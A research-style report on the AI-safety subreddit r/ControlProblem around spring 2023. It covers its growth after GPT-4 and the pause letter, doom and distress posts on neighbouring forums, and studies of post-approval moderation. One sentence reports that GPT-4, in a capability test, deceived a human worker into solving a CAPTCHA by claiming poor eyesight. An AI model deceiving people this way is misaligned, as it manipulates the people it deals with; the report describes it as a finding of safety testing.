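# r/ControlProblem in 2023: the AI alignment subreddit after GPT-4 and the pause letter

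## The subreddit, the events of March 2023 and the growth that followed

r/ControlProblem is the main forum on the website Reddit for discussing the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. Reddit consists of many thousands of such forums, or subreddits. Each has its own topic and rules, and volunteer moderators run it and can remove posts or ban users. Anyone with a free account can join a subreddit and so become one of its subscribers, after which its posts appear in that person's feed. People can usually read a subreddit without joining, and often post there too. Users also vote posts up or down, and a post that does well can reach people who have never heard of the subreddit it came from.

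The name comes from a term that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In Bostrom's sense, the control problem is how the makers of a machine far more capable than any person could ensure that it did what they wanted, when they could not out-think it or count on being able to switch it off. The subreddit uses the term more loosely. Its sidebar defines the problem as ensuring that future advanced AI will be beneficial to humanity, and treats AI safety, superintelligence and the alignment problem as other names for the same subject. Strictly, alignment is the narrower job of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. *In-person AI safety communities*, a directory for people who want to enter the field, calls r/ControlProblem the main subreddit on AI safety and says that it does not keep to the narrow sense of its name.

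In a copy of the sidebar from late 2024, the moderators describe human extinction as a possible default outcome if nobody solves the control problem. The field uses the term "existential risk" for the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. The moderators also quote Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose article in *Time* became one of the events of spring 2023. It is unknown whether the sidebar had the same wording in March 2023.

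*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025), a study of 39 AI-related subreddits, says r/ControlProblem was created on 29 August 2015, about a year after Bostrom's book came out. No account of who set it up, or why, has turned up.

Two other sites also hosted discussions of AI alignment. LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded in 2009, is a forum for long essays on reasoning and AI, and regulars expect people to know many of its earlier posts. The AI Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team launched in 2018, is a narrower site where researchers discuss technical work and only approved members can post directly. The subreddit's sidebar links to it for the latest research. r/ControlProblem was more accessible than either site. Newcomers were supposed to read an introduction before posting, but anyone who already used Reddit could find the subreddit easily, and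 much of its content came from elsewhere.

*Map of the AI Safety Community* draws the field as an imaginary country, in which the size of a town stands for how much a group contributes. Its maker posted it on LessWrong and cross-posted it to r/ControlProblem, a small example of the traffic between the two sites. One LessWrong reader voted it down as off-topic, saying the site's guidelines discouraged discussion of the community itself.

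### From GPT-4 to the Statement on AI Risk

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT introduced the general public to this kind of chatbot. Paying ChatGPT users got the new model the same day. It scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor had scored around the bottom tenth. More relevant to the subreddit's subject, OpenAI's documentation also reported that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. It could not, but in one exercise it got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out) by claiming to have poor eyesight.

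The pause letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments", is dated 22 March, though most press coverage began on 29 March. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, organised the letter. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to one quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. Other AI research could continue.

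The signatories of the pause letter included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning; Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook; Elon Musk; and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The list had more than 1,000 names when the news broke and eventually passed 30,000. Early counts may be inflated because pranksters added false names in the first days.

Yudkowsky did not sign the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. *Time* published his explanation on 29 March, under a headline to the effect that pausing was not enough and that everything had to be shut down. He thought the most likely result of building a superhumanly capable AI under anything like present conditions was the death of everyone on Earth.

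Yudkowsky therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries, rather than the six-month pause the letter's signatories wanted. States would shut down the large computing clusters, cap the computing power that anyone could use to train a model, lower the cap as methods improved, and track every advanced chip sold. They would also have to be willing to use an air strike to destroy a data centre that broke the ban, even at some risk of a wider war. The next day a reporter asked the White House press secretary about the prediction that everyone would die.

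The last of the four events was the Statement on AI Risk, which was much milder in tone. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published it on 30 May. It is a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no measures, which made it easy to sign. Bengio signed again. The other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google at the start of the month to speak more freely about the danger, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. By then PauseAI, a group campaigning for an international halt, had started in the Netherlands.

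All this took 77 days, and the first three events fell within 15. News of the letter and the *Time* article broke almost together, so even a daily count of new subscribers could hardly separate their effects, and a monthly count would combine both with the effect of GPT-4.

### How many people subscribed

No monthly subscriber counts for r/ControlProblem have turned up, nor has any dated figure from before or during 2023. An undated saved copy of the subreddit's front page shows 21,816 subscribers.

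Judging by its posts, the copy was probably saved between mid-November and 20 December 2024. One user disputes whether OpenAI's o1 model, first released in September 2024, already amounts to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks. Another post is titled "Using Dangerous AI, But Safely?", after a video that Robert Miles, who makes films about AI safety, released in mid-November. Nobody mentions o3, the successor to o1 that OpenAI announced on 20 December and that immediately became the focus of the argument about general intelligence. The later limit is less certain than the earlier one, because the copy shows only thirteen posts and their not mentioning o3 is weak evidence.

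A single subscriber count from late 2024 cannot show growth, but it sets a rough ceiling. The count of about 22,000 includes everyone who had joined in nine years and not left, so the 2023 surge could have added at most about that many lasting subscribers. The actual number was lower, since not all of them joined that year.

Some larger forums are better documented. The figures for r/singularity and r/ArtificialInteligence come from The Hive Index, a directory of online communities. Its entry *About r/singularity* covers a subreddit about the prospect of runaway technological progress, and *About r/ArtificialInteligence* covers a general AI forum with a misspelt name. No entry for r/ControlProblem has turned up in the directory.

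| Subreddit | Joined in 2021 | Joined in 2023 | Joined in 2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/ControlProblem | no record | no record | no record | 21,816 (late 2024) |
| r/ArtificialInteligence | 24,000 | 289,000 | 757,000 | about 2.0 million (undated) |
| r/singularity | 42,000 | 1.6 million | 1.8 million | about 4.0 million (2026) |

Both of the larger forums grew enormously in 2023, but that growth shouldn't be credited to the pause letter. The directory has no figure for 2022, yet the yearly gains it lists for r/singularity already add up to about 4.1 million, slightly more than the total membership it reports. Its "2023" figure therefore probably includes people who joined in 2022, including in the weeks after ChatGPT's launch. Both forums also gained more members in 2024 than in 2023, which looks like a long rise in general interest in AI that began before spring 2023 and continued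 after it.

r/ControlProblem probably did not grow as fast as r/singularity, which by the directory's figures had about 13 times as many members at the end of 2023 as at the end of 2021. r/ControlProblem had only 21,816 subscribers in late 2024, so to have matched that growth it would have needed to start with about 1,600 at the end of 2021. That seems very low for a forum then more than six years old, but nothing in the record rules it out.

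The subscriber count also includes people who never post and people who stopped visiting long ago. *How Reddit Grows*, by ARRG, a Reddit research group at the University of Alabama, explains why subscriber counts so rarely fall. Subscribers may leave in annoyance if the posts get worse, but if there are only fewer posts, they may not notice, or may accept that there is less to talk about, and in either case they do not bother to unsubscribe. The group's extreme example is a subreddit about a particular event, which keeps its apparent size after the event has passed. Somebody who joined r/ControlProblem in April 2023 after reading *Time* and lost interest by June would very likely still be among the 21,816 subscribers.

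According to the marketing blog Create and Grow, Reddit replaced the displayed member count with weekly visitors and contributions in September 2025, so nobody can now extend the record from the subreddit's page. The new figures are arguably better measures of how active a forum is, but they aren't comparable with the older member counts.

### How much they posted

Post counts are a better measure of activity. To study how far Reddit users trust generative AI, Pessianzadeh and colleagues retrieved every post they could from their 39 subreddits, covering posts made between 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT was released, and 30 June 2025. Of the 1,944,899 posts they retrieved, 3,434 were from r/ControlProblem, an average of 3.6 a day over 944 days.

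| Subreddit | Posts retrieved | Posts per day | Left after filtering | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/ControlProblem | 3,434 | 3.6 | 203 | 5.9% |
| r/ArtificialInteligence | 75,496 | 80 | 11,007 | 14.6% |
| r/singularity | 77,729 | 82 | 9,111 | 11.7% |
| r/technology | 128,322 | 136 | 13 | 0.01% |
| r/ChatGPT | 402,353 | 426 | 109,448 | 27.2% |

The subreddit was small. r/singularity had about 23 times as many posts and r/ChatGPT 117 times as many. But r/ControlProblem had more posts relative to its membership than r/singularity did. In late 2024 it had about 6,000 subscribers for each daily post, while r/singularity had more than 40,000. People on the smaller forum may have been more engaged, or very large forums may just collect more dormant accounts.

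The overall average of 3.6 posts a day could hide a surge large enough for readers to notice. If users had written 20 posts a day throughout April 2023, that month would account for 600 posts, and the other 2,834 would spread over 914 days at 3.1 a day. A forum with no surge could have the same total. The saved front page weakly suggests that the rate did vary. If it lists posts newest first and omits none, its thirteen posts span at least five and a half days, or a little over two a day. But that is only one week, more than a year after the events of March 2023.

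The study's monthly curve has a peak in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, but it pools the posts that survived filtering from all 39 subreddits. r/ChatGPT supplied nearly half of those posts and r/ControlProblem fewer than one in a thousand, so the number of posts on r/ControlProblem could have tripled or halved that month without visibly changing the curve.

The filtering also accounts for the most misleading number in the table, the 203 posts that remained from r/ControlProblem. They make up 6% of the subreddit's posts, but that figure doesn't measure how much of what people wrote there had to do with generative AI. The researchers kept a post only if it contained a term from their list, which consists mostly of product names and technical labels such as ChatGPT, Claude, OpenAI and LLM. The list includes "AI apocalypse" but not "alignment", "superintelligence", "AGI" or "control problem".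 They then dropped posts that the archive marked as removed or deleted, and posts with no body text, which include most Reddit posts that are just a title and a link. r/technology, where people mainly share news stories, kept 13 posts out of 128,322.

The same rules would exclude eleven of the thirteen posts on the saved front page. Seven have no visible body text, and four of the other six contain no term from the list. The remaining two are a post by a film-maker planning a screenplay about an AI catastrophe, who mentions refining some ideas with Claude, and the argument about o1, which names OpenAI. The excluded posts include a request for the latest knowledge on alignment and the control problem, even though such a request is central to the forum's purpose.

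### The blackout and the archives

Reddit also became harder to track in spring 2023. In April the company announced that it would charge for heavy use of its API, which outside programs use to read the site. Many moderators relied on such programs and protested by closing their forums. According to Rajamani's *The Reddit Blackout*, more than 7,000 communities went private on 12 June 2023. No record shows whether r/ControlProblem was one of them. If it was, the protest would have reduced its activity less than two weeks after the Statement on AI Risk, and a reader of the figures could easily mistake the drop for fading interest.

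The API changes also affected Pushshift, the archive that most academic studies of Reddit had used. Create and Grow, a marketing blog, reports that access to it became restricted. The blog is a weak authority, but the restriction is well known among researchers. Pessianzadeh and colleagues combined Pushshift with a newer archive, Arctic Shift, to cover their whole period. Their count of 3,434 could be slightly low if both archives missed posts. It could also overstate what visitors saw, since it includes removed and deleted posts, which the team filtered out only afterwards.

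The missing data may be recoverable from archived posts, which record when they were posted and normally how many subscribers the subreddit had when the archive copied them. Someone with the files could count r/ControlProblem's posts for each week of 2023 and reconstruct much of its subscriber curve. Without that work, nobody can say how large the surge was or whether it began with GPT-4, the pause letter or the *Time* article.

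## What people posted in 2023: doom, beginners' questions and distress

No archived r/ControlProblem thread from 2023 has turned up, so this report has no dated examples of what newcomers wrote. The saved front page is from late 2024, too late to show what people posted in 2023.

Better records survive from two neighbouring sites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum). The EA Forum belongs to a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of its members consider AI a top priority. People on these sites predicted extinction, asked beginners' questions, proposed their own solutions and asked strangers for help with fear. r/ControlProblem was easy to find, so it probably got all four kinds of post too. Nobody can say how common each kind was, though, so it's unclear how much distress a regular reader would have seen.

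### How much of Reddit's AI talk was about doom

*Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (Qi, Pan and colleagues, 2023) analysed 33,912 comments from 388 subreddits, posted between ChatGPT's release and 8 June 2023, a period that includes all the events of that spring. The researchers searched Reddit for words such as "ChatGPT", "LLM" and "AI", then used software to group comments with similar meanings into 232 topics. The largest topic, with 1,488 comments, was whether AI could be conscious or intelligent. Games came second, and jobs tenth with 581.

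Extinction was not among the ten largest topics, so any topic devoted to it held less than 2% of the comments. Some talk of extinction was probably counted under other topics, such as general intelligence or AI's impact on society. Still, people discussing AI on Reddit that spring seem to have talked mostly about other things.

r/ControlProblem was not among the ten subreddits with the most comments in the sample either. That says little about its size, because the sample did not follow activity closely. r/ChatGPT came only ninth, with 853 comments, although Pessianzadeh and colleagues found several times as many posts there as on r/singularity, which came first.

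*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) gives a more direct estimate for r/ChatGPT. Scenarios of societal collapse or existential threat made up 1.9% of early posts and 1.3% in April 2025. At the forum's average of 426 posts a day, 1.9% is about eight posts a day, more than twice r/ControlProblem's entire output, and 1.3% is five or six. The average covers two and a half years and may not fit any particular month, but Reddit users probably wrote most of their doom posts outside r/ControlProblem.

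### What changed on LessWrong

AI was crowding out other subjects on LessWrong by the time GPT-4 came out. In the site's *Open and Welcome Thread, March 2023*, a user counted ten posts about AI or existential risk on the front page and three about anything else. Another user replied that two of those three had also grown out of work on AI risk. A third didn't expect the flow to slow and recommended the site's topic filter, which they had used to hide discussion of COVID for most of the pandemic.

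The share of posts about doom did not grow as people posted more about AI. A research group examined 884 LessWrong posts tagged as AI risk or alignment, from the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after, and distinguished two ways of writing about risk. "Abstract" posts describe danger from the AI itself, typically a future superintelligence that kills everyone in pursuit of some goal, while "tangible" posts describe danger from people misusing existing systems, for instance to write malware. Software scored each post by its similarity to 32 example sentences of each kind. On a test set of 40 posts, it matched the researchers' agreed classification 85% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers had matched one another.

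Posts about tangible risks rose from 28.5% of the total before ChatGPT to 39.5% after it. When the posts classified with the least confidence were left out, the average post moved towards tangible risk by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, a small to medium effect. The shift after GPT-4 was in the same direction but smaller, at about 0.3, and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers kept only the most clear-cut posts. Most repeat posters wrote both kinds of post, so one group does not seem to have replaced another.

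These are shares, so the number of extinction posts could have grown while their proportion fell. LessWrong's moderators also check every newcomer's first contribution by hand, which is a bigger obstacle to applying the result to r/ControlProblem. If GPT-4 drew many frightened beginners to the site, the moderators would have stopped a lot of them before the researchers could count them. The study mostly records how established members changed what they discussed, and r/ControlProblem's newcomers may have behaved quite differently.

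Beginners did have places to ask questions. The EA Forum's *All AGI Safety Questions Welcome*, an April 2023 thread, invited questions that people had felt too foolish to ask. Amateurs with their own ideas could get a less welcoming response. One of them posted *Alignment, Anger, and Love*, an essay on preparing for superintelligent AI, to LessWrong and r/singularity at the same time. A LessWrong user replied with a long list of other posts to read, and cheerfully admitted that the list was too long. The Reddit copy drew more comments.

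### Requests for help

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing, and it insulted and threatened some people who tested it. One EA Forum user became anxious about AI as a result and asked for help. In the bluntest reply, someone told them to stop reading about the subject altogether unless it was their job. Another user suggested a directory of mental-health services and offered a reason for hope. They said a chatbot that misbehaved in public might alert people to the danger, while bad behaviour hidden until too late would be much worse. The anxious user hoped this was right.

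The fullest account comes from a content writer who posted *An appeal to people who are smarter than me* on the EA Forum in the summer of 2023. She had first worried that ChatGPT would take her job. While looking for information, she found an interview with Geoffrey Hinton and began to worry that AI would kill her. She then looked for a less bleak view and found a podcast with Yudkowsky, who was even more pessimistic than Hinton.

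At first she thought she had discovered a doomsday cult. She spent about a month looking for the moderate expert consensus she assumed existed, but could not find it. A survey of machine-learning researchers gave a median estimate of around 5% for extinction, and a forecasting tournament produced lower figures, but prominent safety researchers put the chance above half. She compared the experience to getting diagnoses from about 30 doctors. Her friends and family thought the whole thing was ridiculous. She could not see how someone with school-level maths could help, and she found it hard to save money or look for a better job when everyone might soon be dead.

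In the replies, someone with a master's degree in machine learning told her that AI was not developing as the pessimists had predicted, and that pessimists spent too much time with one another. Another person suggested replacing general dread with specific questions, such as whether governments would require safety tests for new models. Others recommended a therapist, a daily limit on reading, or paying for GPT-4 to see how often it failed. Two people offered to help her find work in AI safety.

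In the most perceptive reply, a commenter warned her that the forum's members had joined partly because they found such arguments persuasive, so asking them was a bit like taking doubts about hell to a Bible study group. The commenter had followed these debates for years and thought the pessimists had no special knowledge but simply found different arguments convincing. The content writer thanked everyone and said she would stick around.

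Some posters mainly wanted to know whether others shared their fears. *Is anyone else also getting more worried about hard takeoff AGI scenarios?* was a parent's first post on the EA Forum. A hard takeoff is a sudden jump from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. The parent described a visceral fear of how fast OpenAI and its competitors were moving, and thought that solving alignment would not be enough because nobody could trust the result without also securing all the software and hardware underneath it. At least one person replied that they had recently become more worried too.

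In an undated LessWrong thread, someone who was having nightmares wondered whether terminally ill people felt the same way, and asked for tips on staying sane. One answer was to imagine being a character in a science-fiction novel who does something useful when things look grim. Another was to look for weak points in the argument that everyone would be dead within five years.

Some readers blamed the people writing doom posts. An EA Forum user asked them to keep pessimistic posts actionable, so that readers had something to do besides despair. One supporter argued that despair makes people wait passively for disaster, and that anger at AI companies would be more useful, though it also encourages tribalism and can lead to violence. Others objected that writers should care first about whether a post is true. That objection is fair, but it hardly applies to posts that only express hopelessness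 and make no argument, so it is still reasonable to ask those writers for more.

### The advice and where it conflicts

LessWrong members were discussing despair about AI well before ChatGPT and the pause letter. Scammell and DivineMango (2022) first published *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, a LessWrong compilation of resources for people distressed about AI, a year before they updated it in April 2023. They wrote in the update that recent leaps in what AI could do had made the compilation more important. In April 2022, Yudkowsky had published a post suggesting, partly in jest, that people should stop counting on survival and aim to die with dignity, and many LessWrong members responded by describing how they coped. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, a later LessWrong essay, also traces a wave of pessimism to events that month.

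The compilation has more than a dozen essays on how to face the possibility of extinction, and they disagree. The advice in the threads also conflicts. Most of it is to limit exposure, study the arguments, take action or get ordinary therapy, and a frightened beginner could not follow all of it at once.

People who advise limiting exposure think that the reading is part of the problem. In an essay in the compilation, a LessWrong user called Valentine argues that much of the site's talk about alignment is an addictive way of covering emotional pain with intense thought. Valentine thinks readers need to sober up and that another good argument will not help them. But another essay in the collection cautions that any way of coping should keep people in touch with reality, even when it is uncomfortable. In an older piece, Yudkowsky defends grief as a rational response to terrible things.

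The advice to study the arguments conflicts with this most directly. Studying them could help, since the fear may rest on a mistake, but the content writer had already tried it for a month, and every new estimate had made her more confused. The suggestion to set a fixed time each day for research was an attempt at compromise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, avoids the dispute by arguing that a normal life is worth living even for someone who thinks doom is likely and fairly near. That person does not have to settle the probability before saving money or having children.

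Taking action can relieve helplessness, and campaigning later became one way to act. Scientific American's *'AI Anxiety' Is on the Rise* includes experts' suggestions for turning fear of AI into motivation, although it is mainly about work and creativity rather than AI safety. But frightened people may make large decisions based on unreliable estimates. One person who replied to the content writer had almost changed careers because the philosopher Will MacAskill had put the risk of existential catastrophe this century at about 20%, a figure he later lowered to below 1%. In an essay in the compilation, Anna Salamon argues that AI may be an emergency, but not one in which working to exhaustion helps most people.

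Some people said therapy hadn't worked. A LessWrong user who was having a particularly bad time had seen a therapist twice and got only blank looks when trying to explain the problem. *6 Non-Obvious Mental Health Issues Specific to AI Safety*, an EA Forum post, gives a similar illustrative case, in which a therapist treats an anxious woman's fear of AI as irrational and she becomes more anxious because she feels misunderstood.

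The LessWrong user got conflicting advice on this too. One person pointed out that some people who expect doom are neither anxious nor depressed, so a therapist could teach better habits of thought without knowing anything about AI. The same person recommended asking for antidepressants, but another thought that was premature. Others suggested trying several therapists, or finding one from within the community, who wouldn't need the danger explained. That might make the first session easier, but it has the same drawback as the Bible study group, because a therapist who shares the belief may be less able to question it.

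Scammell and DivineMango wrote that there was no right way to respond emotionally and that an approach that suits one person may be bad for another. That is sensible, but it leaves a distressed newcomer with a long reading list on a subject that some of the contributors tell them to stop reading about.

### Studies of AI fears on Reddit in later years

Two later studies looked at distress about AI on Reddit. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, studied posts from 2023 to 2025 on r/AIDangers, which covers mostly the same topics as r/ControlProblem, and r/ChatbotAddiction, where people try to cut down their use of chatbots. They used language models to help assign each post one main theme, and a separate program to estimate its emotions. They report collecting 2,428 posts, but the counts in their table of themes add up to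 1,185.

Of the 1,185 posts, 39% were about dependence, relapse, coping and harm to mental health, and 146 (12%) were about alignment and existential risk. These shares combine the two forums and depend heavily on how many posts came from each, so they don't show the make-up of an AI-risk forum. The emotional differences between topics are more informative, with fear stronger in posts about losing control of AI and about technical risks, and sadness and disgust strongest in posts about dependence. One user was terrified after listening to experts on AI risk and panicked about dying young. People did bring this kind of fear to Reddit forums about AI's dangers, but the study has no figure for r/ControlProblem and none for 2023 alone.

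The other study covers a wider field over a much shorter time. An analyst used 40 search terms, including "AI safety" and "AI replace jobs", to collect Reddit posts from 29 January to 1 March 2026. Removing off-topic communities left 6,374 posts. Software grouped these by meaning, producing 23 clusters the analyst could interpret, and the largest held only about a tenth of the posts. The most negative clusters concerned lost jobs, floods of synthetic content, broken trust in particular AI companies, cheating in schools and the displacement of artists, but not extinction.

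The study is a reason not to assume that distress about AI always means fear of extinction, but it doesn't show that Reddit users had stopped being afraid of extinction or had never been very afraid of it. The program measured the tone of the writing, so someone who calmly explains why AI will probably kill everyone can be rated neutral, while someone furious about a fake video is rated strongly negative. The choice of search terms also affected which clusters could appear. And the posts are from three years after the pause letter, when far more people had come across AI at work and at school, so the study cannot show what frightened people on r/ControlProblem in April 2023.

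### Did the forum harm its readers?

Some people clearly suffered after reading about AI risk. A LessWrong commenter recalled nearly a year of burnout and crying at night after reading an essay in which Yudkowsky explained why he expected AI to kill everyone. The user who had found therapy useless noticed that they felt better when they deliberately avoided the subject, though their beliefs had not changed. This is stronger evidence than most such accounts because it compares the same person with and without the exposure. However, people may find it easier to avoid a frightening subject when they already feel better.

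An earlier parallel is r/Collapse, a subreddit about the collapse of civilisation. In the *Time* article *What Reddit's /r/Collapse Can Teach Us About Doomscrolling*, Perrigo (2020) reported that the subreddit was growing fast and making its users depressed. But 2020 was the first year of the pandemic, and many of the new users may have been depressed before they joined.

Alternatively, anxious people may look for forums like this one. The commenter who cried at night said they had always had a low threshold for fear. The content writer called herself prone to existential anxiety and to fixating on particular topics, and had worried her family with other worst-case scenarios before. *Paranoia, Cognitive Biases and Catastrophic Thought Patterns*, an opinion piece on LessWrong, suggests that belief in an AI apocalypse may attract people with paranoid or obsessive traits, and compares it with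 earlier prophecies of the end of the world. But a historical comparison is weak evidence about the psychology of living people, and it has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

*Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* reports a survey of 3,270 adults in January 2025. Women, older people, retired people and those with little education had the highest average levels of AI anxiety. Respondents to LessWrong's 2023 survey were almost the reverse, with a median age of 29 and nearly nine in ten male at birth. Nobody has comparable figures for r/ControlProblem. The German scale measures fear of how AI will change one's own life, which may be a different worry from the subreddit's.

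The two explanations are also compatible. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review, links existential fear of AI to a low tolerance of uncertainty and a tendency to expect catastrophe, and adds that media stories and warnings from prominent experts may strengthen that fear. A person with those traits could seek out a doom forum and then get worse there. Zhu and colleagues go further, writing at one point that speculation about AI risk alone is enough to make some people panic, especially younger ones. Their data cannot support this, because they had no demographic information about the posters. They also concede elsewhere that they could not tell whether AI caused the distress, amplified an existing problem or was a way of coping with one.

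The order of events suggests that forums did not cause the fear originally. A chatbot, an interview and a podcast had frightened the content writer before she asked the EA Forum for help, and the user upset by Bing was reacting to a product in the news. It seems more likely that such people arrived afraid and that constant reading then kept the fear going. But anyone who asks for help is already frightened, so these threads can't show whether doom posts also upset calm readers, who may never have written anything.

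Reddit's archives would allow a better test, because researchers can follow an account's posts across subreddits. They could check whether people who wrote about fear on r/ControlProblem in 2023 had described anxiety elsewhere before their first visit, and whether they did so more often afterwards. This test would still miss people who only read the subreddit.

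## How the moderators responded

r/ControlProblem's rules require people to read an introduction to the subject before posting, stay on topic and be respectful. They also forbid claiming to have solved the control problem or dismissing it. The only copy found dates from after 2023, so it is unclear which rules the moderators wrote before GPT-4 and which they added because of the newcomers. The moderators seem to have banned claimed solutions after seeing too many of them, but that may have happened before GPT-4, since any forum about a famous unsolved problem attracts such claims and this one was already more than seven years old in March 2023.

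No record has turned up of what the moderators did in 2023, or of any rule there that users or posts needed approval before other people could see the posts. Such a rule would have been an obvious option, since LessWrong's moderators adopted a form of it that April and researchers had already measured its effects in thousands of Facebook groups.

### How an approval system works

In the simplest version, each new post goes into a queue that only the moderators can see, and one of them publishes or rejects it. The moderators have to read everything, and the writer may wait hours or days.

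Screening can also be automated by testing users instead of their posts. When a newcomer submits something, a program withholds it and replies with a link to a short questionnaire. Once the newcomer passes, the program adds the account to a list of approved users and stops withholding its submissions. Moderators have almost nothing to do after writing the questions.

reddit-quiz's *User guide* describes a stricter variant for Reddit, though nothing connects it with r/ControlProblem. Whoever writes a post also writes a quiz about it, and other users have to pass before they can comment. They message a bot, which sends each of them a personal link and allows a limited number of attempts. Without personal links, a prankster could type in somebody else's username, keep failing and lock that person out.

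Other checks use only the text of a post. Reddit's Post Guidance, which Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024) studied, compares a draft with the moderators' rules as the user writes. On r/AskReddit, where every post must be a question, it can warn users that their draft lacks a question mark or stop them from posting it. This works for simple formal rules but would not catch a bad argument about superintelligence.

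The Norwegian broadcaster NRK tried requiring readers to pass a short multiple-choice quiz about certain technology stories before they could comment on them, according to Engadget's *News site requires quiz before you comment* (2017). The quiz made sure they had read past the headline, and the delay might also give them time to calm down. Columbia Journalism Review reported a failure rate of about 66%, but that overstates how many would-be commenters the quiz turned away. About 1,600 of the failures came from one story, for which a staff member named Grut had forgotten to mark the correct answer. Grut also thought many people treated the quizzes as a game and never meant to comment.

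A questionnaire would probably deter people who only want to rant, but it would also deter someone with one sensible question who doesn't think it worth the trouble. In spring 2023, anyone could also have asked ChatGPT for the answers.

### What happened in Facebook groups

The best evidence comes from *Post Approvals in Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022), which studied 233,402 Facebook groups between March and July 2021. The leaders of 8,767 groups turned on a setting that held members' posts until a leader approved them. The researchers matched these with similar groups whose leaders had not changed their moderation settings.

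Moderators usually switched the setting on after a rush of activity. Membership and comments had been growing faster than in the matched groups, and reports and deletions of posts jumped just before the change. Bad posts seem to have mattered more than growth. Given one group that switched and one that did not, a program using only moderation figures up to that day could identify the group that switched about 77% of the time, compared with 65% for a program using only activity figures.

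| Average per group | Before approval | After approval |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | about 80 | about 30 |
| Comments per day | 402 | 233 |
| Comments per post | 7.6 | 13.4 |
| Share of posts reported | 0.75% | 0.10% |

The matched groups had no comparable change. The researchers conclude that the posts got better, and the drop in reports supports that conclusion. The rise in comments per post is weaker evidence, since members who wanted to comment had far fewer posts to choose from. Total discussion shrank by about 42%.

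Fewer posts appeared because leaders approved only about 63% of submissions and members submitted less, falling from 76 posts a day just after the change to 58 four weeks later. The drop in submissions should worry a forum that wants beginners. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could not tell whether the people who gave up had been writing bad posts, or whether newcomers gave up more readily than regulars.

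By the fourth week, the average leader was spending no more time in the group than before, but moderation tools took up about 45% of that time, up from 25%. Groups also tended to appoint more leaders. Leaders did spend more time in some kinds of group, including the largest quarter (those with more than about 24,000 members) and the quarter where leaders dealt with submitted posts fastest.

r/ControlProblem, with its roughly 22,000 subscribers in late 2024, would have been in the second-largest quarter by membership. By activity it was tiny. If its average of 3.6 posts a day had fallen in the same proportion as the Facebook groups' posts, it would have had about 1.4. A group with 80 posts a day can lose fifty and still be lively, but a forum this small could easily go a day with nothing new.

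An automatic questionnaire might reduce the number of posts by less, because nobody would be rejecting them one by one. It would also let through bad posts from anyone who had passed. The researchers followed the groups for only 28 days after the change, which was too short to learn whether members came back once they were used to it.

### Do newcomers ruin a forum?

The case for an approval system depends on newcomers doing damage, a complaint as old as online forums. Regulars on Usenet, an early discussion network, dreaded each September, when new students arrived. In September 1993 the internet provider America Online gave all its members access to Usenet, and newcomers began arriving all year.

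Lin, Salehi and colleagues (2017), in *Better When It Was Smaller*, tested whether the same thing happens to subreddits. They analysed more than 45 million comments from ten subreddits that Reddit had made "defaults" in 2013 or 2014, so that every new account joined them automatically. One of them, r/NotTheOnion, went from 239,805 subscribers to over 3 million in a year. Because Reddit's staff typically chose the defaults, the researchers could be fairly confident that the influx of newcomers caused any sudden change.

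They found little lasting harm. The average comment's score (upvotes minus downvotes) fell by about 0.35 points during a six-month transition, but over the next twelve months it was about 0.3 points higher than before the change. Comments containing complaints such as "shitpost" became slightly rarer, and the subreddits' topics stayed as distinct from the rest of Reddit as before. Users did concentrate on a smaller share of the posts. In months when a subreddit had an unusually high share of deleted comments, above roughly 10%, its scores averaged 0.6 points higher.

 

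The scores are a poor measure of quality, because newcomers vote too. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the comments had improved or newcomers were outvoting dissatisfied regulars. This uncertainty matters more on a specialist forum. The ten subreddits covered subjects such as photographs, books and television, where a newcomer's opinion is about as good as anyone's. On r/ControlProblem, newcomers might vote up a confident argument that the regulars had seen refuted many times.

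The researchers also warn that smaller or niche forums may react differently. In their data, growth affected the crowding into fewer posts most when a subreddit had few active users, which is not encouraging for r/ControlProblem. Their result on deletions is more hopeful and agrees with an earlier study of r/NoSleep, a horror-story forum. That study attributed the forum's survival to consistent enforcement, members who corrected one another, and automatic tools.

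### What LessWrong did in April 2023

LessWrong's traffic had doubled in a year, and its moderators thought newcomers were already lowering the quality of the site. They announced stricter rules in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, which was online by 4 April 2023, within a week of Yudkowsky's *Time* article. A moderator would have to approve new users' comments before they appeared. Users would also need a small amount of karma, the points they earn from other people's votes, before they could vote, which addresses the risk that newcomers outvote regulars.

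One moderator compared a first post to a university application and said newcomers should state their main point in about three sentences and save fiction and long manifestos for later. Posts about AI had to meet a higher standard because there were so many of them. The moderator advised people whose AI posts fell short to read for about 16 hours, spend about four more hours thinking about one smaller question, and then try again.

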